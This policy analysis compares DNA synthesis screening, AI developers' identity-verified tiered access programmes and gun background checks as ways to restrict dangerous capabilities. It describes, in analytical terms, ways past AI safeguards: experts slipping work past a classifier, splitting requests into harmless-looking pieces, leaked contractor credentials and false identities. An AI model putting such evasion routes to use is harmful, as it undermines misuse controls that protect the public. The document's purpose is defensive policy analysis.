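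The main test included only honest customers. In a small additional test, the researchers gave ten AI set-ups the profile of a fabricated customer. All ten identified most of the warning signs, but eight confused the customer's invented company with a real Belgian company of the same name and used accurate facts about the real company to clear the fake one. A single test case can't give a reliable error rate, but it suggests that 90% accuracy on honest customers is a poor guide to performance against someone trying to deceive the screener.

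### The law in late 2026

DNA synthesis screening was voluntary for most of its history. The US government published guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2023, but neither version was binding. As recently as July 2026, Acelas and colleagues wrote that no jurisdiction explicitly required DNA suppliers to screen their customers.

The first American rule with some force behind it was the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening of April 2024. It required people buying DNA with federal research money to use only suppliers that screened, and suppliers attested to their own screening. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the rule's two planned stages. From April 2025, suppliers would check sequences of at least 200 nucleotides against official lists of dangerous agents. From October 2026, they would lower the minimum to 50 nucleotides, look for sequences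 that contribute to disease even if they come from no listed organism, and watch for dangerous sequences split across several short orders.

The second stage never took effect in that form. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The White House published the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on 5 November 2026, 15 months after that deadline.

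The new policy is considerably stricter, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screening tool that NIST has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers itself, replacing the old system of self-certification. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

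| Place | Rule | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Framework of April 2024 | Replaced | Recipients of federal research money, while it applied |
| United States | National Policy of November 2026 | In force by stages until October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| United States | Bills S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Pending in Congress | Nobody yet |
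| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Published, voluntary | Nobody |
| European Union | Biotech Act | Proposed, with adoption expected in 2027 | Nobody yet |

The policy does not cover companies or individuals who take no federal funds, so they can still buy from a supplier that checks nothing. *A risk-based framework* estimates that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers that serve both federally and privately funded buyers may well screen everyone, but those that serve only private buyers have little reason to. As NTI notes, the policy's preamble recognises that responsible firms have had to compete with ones that skip the safeguards.

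S. 3741, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would extend screening to the private sector. It has unusual support for a regulation. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, and FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists leaders of American DNA manufacturers among the other signatories. But the bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, so NTI is already aiming for the next Congress.

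The European proposal would go further than any rule in force in the United States. It would cover every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of global annual revenue. China has no national rule, although some of its major suppliers, including BGI, belong to the IGSC and say they screen.

American rules also affect foreign suppliers, which must comply to sell to federally funded laboratories. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States buys 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and that rules covering the whole US market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. The November policy covers only part of that market, so it must affect a smaller share of orders.

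Biologists who welcome the policy still see problems with it. According to a Chinese news report by 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, Kevin Esvelt of MIT called it a commendable start but was unhappy that it does not cover orders shorter than 50 nucleotides. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that people can alter pathogens in many ways without ordering synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time.

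### Lessons for AI models

DNA screening is easier because synthetic DNA is a physical product that a limited number of companies make. The most capable hosted AI models also come from only a few developers.

Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, are the closest thing in this field to open-weight models. The new US policy requires each new machine to block any job that a verified screening tool hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This is a sensible rule for a machine that comes from an identifiable factory, but it would be very hard to apply to open-weight models, because a user can delete such a restriction from software far more easily than from a sealed machine. The rule also doesn't cover synthesisers that laboratories already own. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy those back but doesn't require it. Monrad and colleagues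 say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers.

Partial coverage gives much less protection than the share of suppliers that screen suggests. If four in five suppliers screen orders, and each of those stops 90% of malicious ones, a criminal who picks a supplier at random has a 72% chance of being stopped. Over five independent attempts, the chance that at least one order ships is 81%. A criminal who knows which suppliers don't screen needs only one attempt. For this reason, Monrad and colleagues want rules and disclosures to leave bad actors unsure which companies might let an order through. AI developers can't rely on that uncertainty, because anyone can test a model's refusals with a few messages, and benchmarks such as BioTIER publish the results of such tests.

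If the first supplier to refuse the criminal also tells the FBI, the remaining four attempts become much riskier for the criminal. The United States is building such reporting into its DNA rules, while AI companies usually block a request without reporting it. Nearly all blocked AI requests come from innocent people, so reporting every one would be absurd. DNA suppliers have the same problem with flagged orders, and they deal with it by having a person review each flag before reporting it.

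Copying that human review would be difficult for an AI company. Suppose a chatbot receives a billion requests a day and its classifier flags 0.05% of them, the rate in Anthropic's test on real traffic. That makes 500,000 flags a day. At 15.6 minutes each, reviewing them would take more than 16,000 people working eight-hour days and cost about $7 million a day. The AI-assisted check would cut that to about $590,000. The delay would also be more noticeable. DNA takes days to make and deliver, so a customer may not notice a 15-minute review, but someone in the middle of a conversation with a chatbot will. It therefore makes more sense for an AI company to verify a user once and rely on the result for many requests.

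A list of forbidden DNA sequences can't catch a newly designed sequence that isn't on it, and a list of forbidden topics or known weapons has the same weakness. AI classifiers have one advantage, since they can respond to the meaning of a request and don't need a close match. But toxin experts found much the same gap in Anthropic's classifier when they got most of their work past it.

Acelas and colleagues asked their screeners to check four facts about each customer. Three concern the institution, its email domain or the customer's place in it, and the fourth concerns sanctions. A fifth task, searching for relevant past work, comes closest to testing the purpose of an order, but it shows only that the customer has done similar research before. The scientists behind the chikungunya proposal could probably have passed most of these checks, since they appeared to be real researchers at real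 institutes. Anthropic was worried about who might eventually use the results, which can't be determined from an email domain or a list of publications.

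## Identity checks and tiered access to AI models

An AI company can check a person or organisation once and then relax its classifiers for whoever passes, rather than review each suspicious request as a DNA supplier does. Anthropic and OpenAI now do this for hacking, and OpenAI also does it for biology.

### What a check can establish

Suppose the penetration tester applies for permission to write exploits with an AI model. The table lists five things the company would like to know, from easiest to hardest to establish.

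| What the company wants to know | Evidence that helps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant is a real person | A passport and a live selfie | The passport is forged or stolen |
| The applicant is unique, not a banned user returning | Comparison with earlier applicants' documents | The banned user pays somebody else to apply |
| The applicant is qualified | An exam certificate, or public credit for finding flaws | Criminals can pass exams |
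| The target's owner has authorised the task | A signed contract | It covers one target for a few weeks |
| The applicant means no harm | Past conduct and later behaviour | Nobody can observe an intention |

Identity documents can show only whether an applicant is real and unique. To check uniqueness, the company has to keep a record of each applicant and compare new applicants against those records. If it deletes them to protect people's privacy, a banned user can come back with the same passport.

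A certificate in offensive security shows that someone knows how to break into computers, but capable criminals know this too. Requiring one may still prevent harm, because unqualified criminals may have the most to gain from access. On the easiest attack in the RAND hacking trial, AI helped novices more than trained people, though this result comes from a single attack and models from 2025.

Authorisation depends on the target and the date. A security tester may have a hospital's permission to use an exploit against its web server in March, but no permission to use the same exploit against the company that maintains the server, or against either of them in April.

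A user's intent is hard to judge, even for someone who has read their requests. Anthropic investigated the biologists behind the chikungunya proposal and still didn't claim they meant harm. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* nevertheless described researchers using the company's models to develop biological weapons. WDBO, a Florida radio station, reported that Anthropic had blocked research that "could have led to biological weapons", which is closer to the company's own account.

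### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic replaced the single level of access in its programme for verified security professionals with three levels. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and flight software |
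| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual who wants Defense Access has to show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants describe their security work. Organisations also attest that their staff log in with more than a password and that they replace their API keys (the codes that let software use the model) at least every seven days. The login rules become stricter on 15 December.

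Red Team Access requires evidence of skill as well. A penetration-testing firm can offer a single item in its own name, such as an accreditation from the industry body CREST or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm with no such item must show all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
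- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

An in-house attack-testing team must prove that its employer runs a serious security programme, for example with a current security certificate or a bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. The team must also name its leader, give its approximate size, and supply evidence of skill, such as a redacted test report. Every organisation in this tier must attest that it runs background checks.

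Anthropic prefers evidence that it can verify independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. These requirements are sensible, and inventing a firm that meets them would take a lot of work. But they mostly establish competence rather than good intentions. A criminal could earn a CVE credit by reporting one flaw, then keep the next one for an attack.

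Anthropic largely trusts applicants to check that their penetration tests are authorised, which is what distinguishes them from break-ins. In-house teams confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance, but the application doesn't require them to submit each approval. Requiring every approval would be slow, since a team of 75 might start several tests a week.

Specialized Access is for the few teams whose work Red Team Access still blocks. These teams must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government, but doesn't explain what the government checks or whether it can veto an applicant. A government could in principle consult criminal and intelligence records that no AI company has.

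Some uses remain off limits in all three tiers: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent. The rule against stated malicious intent will stop only criminals careless enough to reveal it. Passing the check affects only cybersecurity requests, so the ordinary biology classifier still applies to a verified tester.

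By default, approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems. A firm that tests its clients' networks needs a second approval, which takes about a week. Its staff can then use Claude for clients and deliver the finished work after reviewing it, but the clients can't prompt the model. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that would let a firm's customers do so.

Anthropic says Red Team reviews are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. An applicant who qualifies for a lower tier gets that access while waiting. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, which helps an honest applicant who sent the wrong document. The terms describe no separate appeal, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time at its sole discretion.

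Members must also let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse, and by default people can review what the automated systems flag. But organisations that are already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos models can use the programme for internal work with nothing retained.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's slightly older equivalent opened in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and the company later added tiers for people willing to prove that they defend systems professionally, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The main tiers are now Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for penetration testing and writing exploits.

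Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid account and pass an identity check that includes a government ID. They also need a hardware security key, a small device that stores a login secret that can't be copied off it. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave 1 September 2026 as the deadline for existing members to comply, but OpenAI now gives 1 October.

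A hardware key makes it much harder to steal an account with a fake login page, and it prevents users from sharing an account just by sending someone the password. It doesn't stop an approved user from typing in a friend's requests.

Only organisations can apply for Red, which involves stronger verification. Approved organisations get GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work, but need further approval for its successor, GPT-6 Cyber. Access starts only once an administrator enables it, and on newer models users have to select Daybreak for each request or session. Approved testers therefore do ordinary work under the standard safeguards, which should limit the damage if someone else gets into their account.

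OpenAI limits Blue users' extra access to weaker models and safer tasks. They get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not from GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic, by contrast, includes its Mythos models in every tier and relies on classifiers to keep Defense Access users from writing exploits. This is more generous to independent researchers, but also riskier. A criminal who gets into a Blue account still faces the standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest models, whereas one with Defense Access can try to bypass the tier's limits on Anthropic's most capable model.

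OpenAI has also acknowledged a technical fault in its verification process and apologised for the disruption. After correcting the fault, it removed the affected Blue accounts' access and told their owners to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI doesn't say whether the fault had let unqualified people in. Its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Daybreak is also not available in every region.

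### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI built a separate family of models for biology, called GPT-Rosalind. It opened them to qualified business customers in the United States in April 2026 and to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists three conditions for access: legitimate research with a clear public benefit, proper safety oversight, and a secure system that only approved users can enter.

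OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* also describes two tiers, Discovery for everyday work such as reading papers and planning experiments, and Research for frontier biology. OpenAI gives Discovery users an older model and monitors them more strictly than Research users. This would make sense if Research applicants face a more thorough check at the start, because OpenAI would then need to learn less about them from their behaviour.

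OpenAI grants access to organisations or individual laboratories. A verified representative applies, and someone with authority over the organisation's account accepts the terms. At an American university without its own business agreement, the head of a laboratory can apply. One laboratory's approval doesn't extend to others with the same university email domain. OpenAI forbids approved users from sharing their credentials or offering the model through their own products.

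At its launch, GPT-Rosalind beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of research skills. A laboratory that OpenAI turned away therefore lost some capability, but could still do much of the same work with a general-purpose model. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes another route, which lets vetted organisations use the company's general models for legitimate biology. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offers trusted access to vetted developers and government partners who work on defences against biological threats.

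### Missing error rates

In their accounts of these programmes, Anthropic and OpenAI don't say how many people applied, how many they approved or refused, or how many approved users turned out to be malicious. Outsiders therefore can't estimate the detection rate or false-positive rate of either company's checks. The 50,000 applicants and 90% detection rate used earlier to compare screening with withholding remain illustrative.

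Neither of the two closest published figures answers the question. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for violating its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026, but these accounts came from its general user base, mostly before tiered access existed. Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that almost none of the misuse cases in its latest threat report involved Fable or Mythos-class models. The exception was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model.

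That is mildly reassuring about the vetted users of Mythos. But the report covers only selected cases of misuse that Anthropic noticed, all from before the October expansion. Even a perfect record would prove little with so few users. If 200 approved organisations had committed no misuse, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), far higher than the base rates discussed earlier.

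A test like the one MIT ran on DNA suppliers would be more informative. Researchers could send each AI company applications from invented firms and from genuine testers, and count how many of each it approved. The test would cost very little compared with building the models.

### Matching credentials to topics

The companies' programmes approve a user for a broad class of work. Wybitul's proposal, sketched for pathogen biology at the start, would instead check the user's credentials according to the topic of each answer. Experts would divide a field into categories and choose a credential for each, and the system would refuse to give a restricted answer until the user had shown the required credential.

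The categories could be quite narrow. Obtaining a dangerous microbe, growing it, purifying it and running the specialised equipment require separate pieces of knowledge, and a student might need only to know how to run the equipment. If the classifier could not clearly assign an answer to a category, the system could log the exchange for extra review instead of refusing.

Wybitul's proposal would make it harder for a malicious user to get an alarming question answered by splitting it into several ordinary ones. Today's classifiers can miss the pieces because each looks harmless. The proposed system would refuse borderline pieces by default, so the user would need a real credential, not just clever wording.

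Wybitul estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. That figure is an average over all users. A microbiologist might run into the requirement constantly, although verifying once would remove most of the burden.

Wybitul also argues that access controls are a strict improvement if a company demands credentials only for requests it would otherwise refuse. This is clearly true for honest users, who can still accept the refusal instead of providing credentials, but it is less clear for everyone else, because some malicious people will hold credentials and get answers that nobody could get before. Wybitul replies that strict enough requirements can deter the overwhelming majority of them. That may be enough for a hacking tool, but for a pandemic virus the few who aren't deterred are the main worry. Nobody has yet tested the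 whole scheme.

### Having institutions vouch for researchers

Software can't reliably predict whether a newly designed protein is dangerous, so *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues for relying less on judging the design and more on knowing the designer. Its three-layer proposal is modeled on know-your-customer checks, which require banks to verify who a customer is and judge the risk they pose.

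A scientist who wants to use an AI tool for biological design applies through a university, company or other research institution. The institution confirms the scientist's identity, role and purpose, and accepts responsibility for the vetting. The company hosting the tool decides which institutions to trust, and sets them stricter requirements for more dangerous models. It excludes anyone who is on a government sanctions list or has been convicted under biological weapons laws. An institution can also sponsor an independent researcher.

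Software then compares each design with known pathogens and hazardous functions. If a design resembles a viral protein, a reviewer lets the work continue when the user has a stated interest in influenza vaccines, but looks further when the user claims to study mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of cells.

The host also watches for patterns that build up over weeks, such as repeated flagged designs. A person must review the evidence before the host suspends anyone.

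This comes closer to checking users' purpose than anything in Anthropic's application form, because the host can compare what users do with what they said they would do. It would have been less reliable in the chikungunya case, because the military institute where the work was planned might well have vouched for the researchers. Feldman and colleagues concede that a state could set up a front institution, that a patient insider would be hard to catch, and that the scheme can't control models people run on their own machines.

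Institutions may also vouch too readily. A university gains from its scientists' grants and papers, and it can't see what they ask the model. Feldman and colleagues propose that an institution that repeatedly vouches for problem users should lose access for all its staff. That would give it a strong reason to be careful, but a large university's honest virologists could lose access because of a few colleagues.

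Feldman and colleagues would also have hosts share a list of the people and institutions they ban. Suppose three hosts each independently catch half of their malicious users and wrongly ban 1% of honest ones. A shared list would raise the share of malicious users who lose access to all three from one in eight to seven in eight, but it would also raise the share of honest users locked out of all three from one in a million to about 3%. A shared list therefore needs a good appeals process, which they leave each host to design.

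### How access leaks

Access can spread from people who passed a check to people who never applied, however good the check is. The best-documented case involved Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to the selected partners in Project Glasswing.

A small group in a private Discord chat gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day the company announced it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report, they used the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that they guessed where to find the model by using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

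The incident combined three kinds of leak: an insider, shared credentials and a compromised partner. No check on Glasswing's member organisations would have helped, because the group got in through a contractor's account. The group reportedly used the model regularly but not for hacking, and showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating. According to The Next Web, the company said it had no evidence that the access reached its core systems or spread beyond the contractor's environment.

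David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access to Mythos, so a leak "was bound to happen". For example, if 5,000 people have access and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is over 99%. Lindner also inferred that China must already have breached the model, but offered no evidence beyond how easily this leak happened.

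The same calculation helps explain Anthropic's seat limits. At the same invented rate, a team of 75 has about a 7% chance of a leak in a year, and a team of 25 about 2.5%. To enforce these limits, Anthropic counts administrators as users and cuts off an organisation's whole team if it exceeds its limit. It also admits only people from the team named in the application. But a programme with 200 full teams of 75 would have 15,000 users, and a leak somewhere would again be almost certain.

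False accounts are another route. The operator of the platform behind the chikungunya research used them to return after a ban, but they were ordinary accounts, which are easier to replace than a place in a vetted programme.

### Making repeat attempts costly and traceable

An imperfect check can still help a lot, mainly by making each attempt slower. A criminal trying to get past a classifier can reword a prompt ten times in a few minutes. Ten applications for Red Team Access would take nearly seven months, with two weeks for each decision and a week's wait after each refusal. Anthropic could also compare each application with the previous ones, so later attempts would probably have a worse chance than the first.

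The criminal can avoid that comparison by applying under a new identity each time, but must pay for each one. If a convincing false identity costs k and the check stops a share s of attempts, getting in costs k ÷ (1 − s) on average. At an invented price of $1,000 and a 90% detection rate, that is $10,000. The cost per useful answer then depends on how soon monitoring leads the company to ban the account. It is $10 if the ban comes after 1,000 useful answers and $100 if it comes after 100.

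These costs would deter someone who sends scam emails for small sums. They matter much less to a government, or to someone who needs only a few answers to complete a biological weapon. Tiered access therefore probably works better against crimes that require heavy, repeated use of a model than against a single catastrophic attack.

Identity checks also leave a trail for investigators at little cost. Wybitul puts the one-time price of a commercial check at under $2 per user, so checking 50,000 applicants would cost less than $100,000. The trail deters people who fear arrest, such as most employees of a penetration-testing firm, but it doesn't deter a hacker whose government approves of the attack.

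Records of who used a model and what they asked are useful only if someone checks them. The Discord group had reportedly been using Mythos for about two weeks when Bloomberg published its story, and Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote two days later that the group still had access. Harmless use is admittedly hard to spot because it doesn't look like an attack. There are also fewer records for organisations with a data-retention exemption. If one of their approved users misuses Claude, Anthropic may know exactly who had access but have no stored record of what they asked.

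## Firearms licensing and background checks

Governments have restricted gun purchases for decades, using three kinds of control that vary in strictness. In a record check, which takes minutes, the shop looks the buyer up in official databases before handing over the gun. A licence requires police approval in advance, which often involves fingerprints, a safety course and a wait of weeks or months. A ban keeps a class of weapon, such as semi-automatic rifles, from nearly everyone. The equivalents for AI models are quick applicant screening, thorough screening and withholding.

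### The American background check

In the United States, the Brady Act of 1993 requires licensed dealers to check their customers. Since 1998 they have used the National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS), which the FBI runs. A purchase goes like this:

1. The buyer shows photo ID and fills in a federal form with questions about convictions, drug use, restraining orders and other legal bars to owning a gun. Lying on it is a crime.
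2. The dealer sends the buyer's name, date of birth and other details to the FBI or, in some states, to a state agency.
3. Software searches databases of criminal histories, warrants, protection orders and people whom the law bars for other reasons.
4. If nothing matches, the dealer can usually complete the sale within minutes. If something does, an examiner reads the record and approves, denies or delays the sale.
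5. During a delay, the examiner asks courts and police for whatever is missing, such as whether an arrest led to a conviction.
6. If no answer comes within three business days, federal law lets the dealer sell the gun anyway.

Private sellers who aren't in the gun business don't have to run a check under federal law, though many states require one.

NICS processed 25.05 million checks in 2025, 36% below the 2020 record of 39.3 million, according to Beautiful Public Data's *U.S. Firearm Background Checks Declined for Fifth Straight Year in 2025*. Many of the 2025 checks had nothing to do with a sale. The firearm industry's trade association, NSSF, adjusts the total to track purchases more closely and counted 14.6 million checks for the year, according to The Shooting Wire's *NSSF adjusted NICS background checks for December Q4 and annual 2025* (2026). The adjusted total still isn't a count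 of guns sold, because one check can cover several guns and 28 states issue permits that let the holder buy without a new check.

NTD's *Gun Background Checks on Black Friday at Record Low* cites FBI figures of more than 500 million checks and more than two million denials since 1998, a denial rate of about 0.4%. The rate for actual buyers is probably higher, since some states repeatedly recheck the same permit holders. In *Few Individuals Denied Firearms Purchases Are Prosecuted* (2018), the US Government Accountability Office counted about 112,000 denials in 8.6 million federal checks in fiscal year 2017, or 1.3%. Fuller statistics come out slowly, and the Justice Department's statistics bureau published its national count for 2021 in August 2025 (BJS, 2025).

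None of these figures measures the share of would-be shooters that the checks identify. Most of the people the system turns away would never have shot anyone, and some of the rest can buy from a private seller instead.

### Three business days

The three-day rule lets a sale go ahead by default if the background check isn't finished in time. In April 2015 a man in South Carolina tried to buy a pistol soon after admitting to the police that he had possessed drugs, which should have disqualified him. The FBI examiner contacted the wrong police department and never saw the report of his admission. When the three days ran out, the shop sold him the gun, and in June he murdered nine people at a church in Charleston.

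If the FBI finds out after a sale that the buyer was ineligible, it asks the federal agency that enforces gun laws to find the buyer, who is now armed, and take the gun back. The FBI made several thousand such requests a year in the late 2010s.

The law permits the sale after three days but doesn't require it, and some large retailers, including Walmart, wait for an answer. In 2022 Congress extended the wait to up to ten business days for buyers under 21 whose juvenile records need further review.

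Which default is better depends on what a wait costs, and that is usually much less than the cost of a refusal. The rule for setting a classifier's threshold works here too, with d, the cost to an eligible buyer of waiting, in place of the value of access. If p is the chance that an unresolved buyer is ineligible and h is the expected harm of selling to one, holding the sale is better when

p > d ÷ (d + h)

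Suppose 200,000 checks a year are still open after three days and 4,000 of those buyers turn out to be ineligible (round numbers for illustration). Waiting for the results would delay 49 eligible buyers for each ineligible one it stopped, so it is worthwhile if one sale to an ineligible buyer does more harm than 49 delays. That is almost certainly true when the delayed buyers want sporting rifles, but it is harder to judge when they want a gun because a violent former partner has made threats.

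The best argument for approving applications by default is that the agency then has to answer in time or take the blame. If unanswered applications are refused instead, the agency can block lawful purchases simply by being slow, and it has little reason to hire more examiners. A default to refuse therefore needs its own deadline, after which the applicant can demand a decision from someone else.

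### False denials

Critics of the system, most prominently the economist John Lott, say that it often mistakes innocent buyers for criminals with similar names and birth dates. As evidence, they cite how few denials lead to prosecution. Of the 112,000 denials in 2017, federal agents investigated about 12,700, and prosecutors had taken up 12 cases by the following June. Critics argue that the government would have prosecuted far more of these buyers if they were really criminals who had lied on a federal form.

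This is weak evidence of false denials. Prosecutors have to prove that a buyer knowingly lied, and many would rather spend their time on violent crime. A man with an old conviction who honestly believed he could own a gun would be correctly denied, but prosecutors would have no realistic chance of convicting him.

The FBI's low reversal rate is also weak evidence that it makes few wrongful denials, though defenders of the system cite it and note that anyone can appeal. As a hypothetical example, suppose the FBI denies 100,000 people, 20,000 appeal, and 5,000 win. Dividing reversals by denials gives an error rate of 5%. But a quarter of the appeals succeeded, so if the people who didn't appeal had equally good cases, the true rate would be 25%.

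More generally, if a share r of all denials ends in reversal, and a wrongly denied person has a chance q of both appealing and winning, the share of denials that were wrong is

r ÷ q

With r at 5%, the error rate is 10% if half of the wrongly denied people appeal and win, and 20% if only a quarter do. Even someone with an airtight case may not appeal, because it can involve fingerprints, court papers and months of waiting for one gun. But people who know they were rightly denied have even less reason to appeal, so the 25% is probably too high. Some reversals happen because a court corrected its own records, and in those cases the FBI's matching was fine but the data was wrong.

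Checking a random sample of denials against fingerprints, whether or not anyone appealed, would settle the dispute. An AI company could do the same with rejected applications, which would take perhaps a few hundred careful reviews.

Privacy rules make some of these errors recur. The FBI must destroy an approved buyer's identifying details within 24 hours, so a person cleared after a mistaken match can be wrongly matched again at the next purchase. Buyers can avoid this by joining the Voluntary Appeal File, which keeps their fingerprints and gives them a number to give at later purchases.

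### Licences compared with checks alone

American states provide a rough test of whether a licence adds anything to a record check. In 1995, Connecticut began requiring a handgun permit, which involved a safety course and fingerprinting. Missouri repealed its permit law in 2007. In 1991, California extended record checks to private sales and barred people convicted of violent misdemeanours from buying guns, but didn't introduce such a licence.

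Most of the studies use a method called synthetic control. *Association Between Connecticut's Permit-to-Purchase Handgun Law and Homicides* (Rudolph et al., 2015) estimates what would have happened in Connecticut without the law by using a weighted average of other states whose homicide rates had moved like Connecticut's before 1995. The estimated effect is the difference between Connecticut's actual homicide rate and that average afterwards. *Purchaser Licensing, Point-of-Sale Background Check Laws, and Firearm Homicide and Suicide* (McCourt et al., 2020) applies the same method to four states, and *California's comprehensive background check and misdemeanor violence prohibition policies and firearm mortality* (Castillo-Carniglia et al., 2019) applies it to California. *Effects of the Repeal of Missouri's Handgun Purchaser Licensing Law on Homicides* (Webster et al., 2014) uses a regression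 across states instead.

| Change in the law | Study | Estimated effect on firearm homicide |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut adopts permits | Rudolph and colleagues | 40% lower over ten years |
| Connecticut adopts permits | McCourt and colleagues | 27.8% lower, with data to 2017 |
| Missouri repeals permits | Webster and colleagues | 23% higher, with data to 2010 |
| Missouri repeals permits | McCourt and colleagues | 47.3% higher |
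| California widens record checks | Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues | No net change over ten years |
| Maryland and Pennsylvania widen record checks | McCourt and colleagues | No consistent change |

The pattern favours licences, but it rests on very few states. When only one state adopts a law, researchers judge uncertainty by pretending that each of the other states adopted it and counting how often an equally large gap appears by chance. With 39 other states, even the largest gap can't produce a P value below 1 in 40. The Connecticut estimate is also sensitive to the choice of comparison, because the 2015 study compared Connecticut with a mixture of states that was mostly Rhode Island, and a few unusual years in one small state could create an apparent effect.

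McCourt and colleagues found that homicides without guns also rose in Missouri, by 18.1%, which repealing a gun law can hardly explain. If whatever caused that rise affected gun homicides equally, the repeal accounts for an increase in gun homicides of about 25% (1.473 ÷ 1.181). That is close to the 23% in the earlier study and more believable than 47%.

RAND has reviewed this literature for a decade. Its final scheduled edition of *The Science of Gun Policy* draws on 207 studies, and RAND (2026) reports "increased confidence" that permit laws may reduce homicides. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that RAND still finds only "limited" evidence that permits reduce firearm and total homicides. It also reports that RAND finds "moderate" evidence, one step higher, that background checks by dealers reduce firearm homicides and that extending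 checks to private sales reduces total homicides.

RAND's ratings describe how sure it is that an effect exists, not how large it is, which is why they appear to reverse the table. Few states have adopted or repealed permit laws, so there is less to study. Other reviewers rate the same evidence more highly. County Health Rankings' *Firearm licensing laws* calls the evidence that licensing reduces gun homicides and suicides "strong", which seems too confident for a finding that depends so heavily on two states.

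It is also unclear which part of a licence reduces deaths. RAND finds moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce both firearm suicides and total homicides, even though a waiting period doesn't screen anyone. Some of a licence's benefit may therefore come from making people wait, rather than from what the police learn about them.

### Australia's 1996 ban

The best-known ban followed the murder of 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, in April 1996. Under the National Firearms Agreement, Australia's governments banned semi-automatic rifles and shotguns for most owners and bought back hundreds of thousands of guns. The agreement also required every owner to register their guns, hold a licence and have a genuine reason for owning them.

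*Australia's 1996 gun law reforms* reports 13 mass shootings (five or more people killed) in the 18 years before the reforms and none in the ten and a half years after. At the old rate, about 7.6 would have been expected, and if such shootings happen independently, the chance of seeing none is roughly one in 2,000. But New Zealand, where semi-automatic rifles stayed legal, also had none for more than a decade after 1997. The next was in 2019, when a licensed owner with no disqualifying record murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch.

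The dispute is sharper for ordinary gun deaths because these were already falling before the reforms. A 20-year follow-up, summarised in Macquarie University's *Australia 20 years after gun reform no mass shootings, declining firearm deaths*, found that total firearm deaths fell by 3% a year before the reforms and 5% a year after them. Over 20 years, that difference means about a third fewer deaths in the final year than if the earlier trend had continued. The change in trend was statistically significant for suicides but not for homicides.

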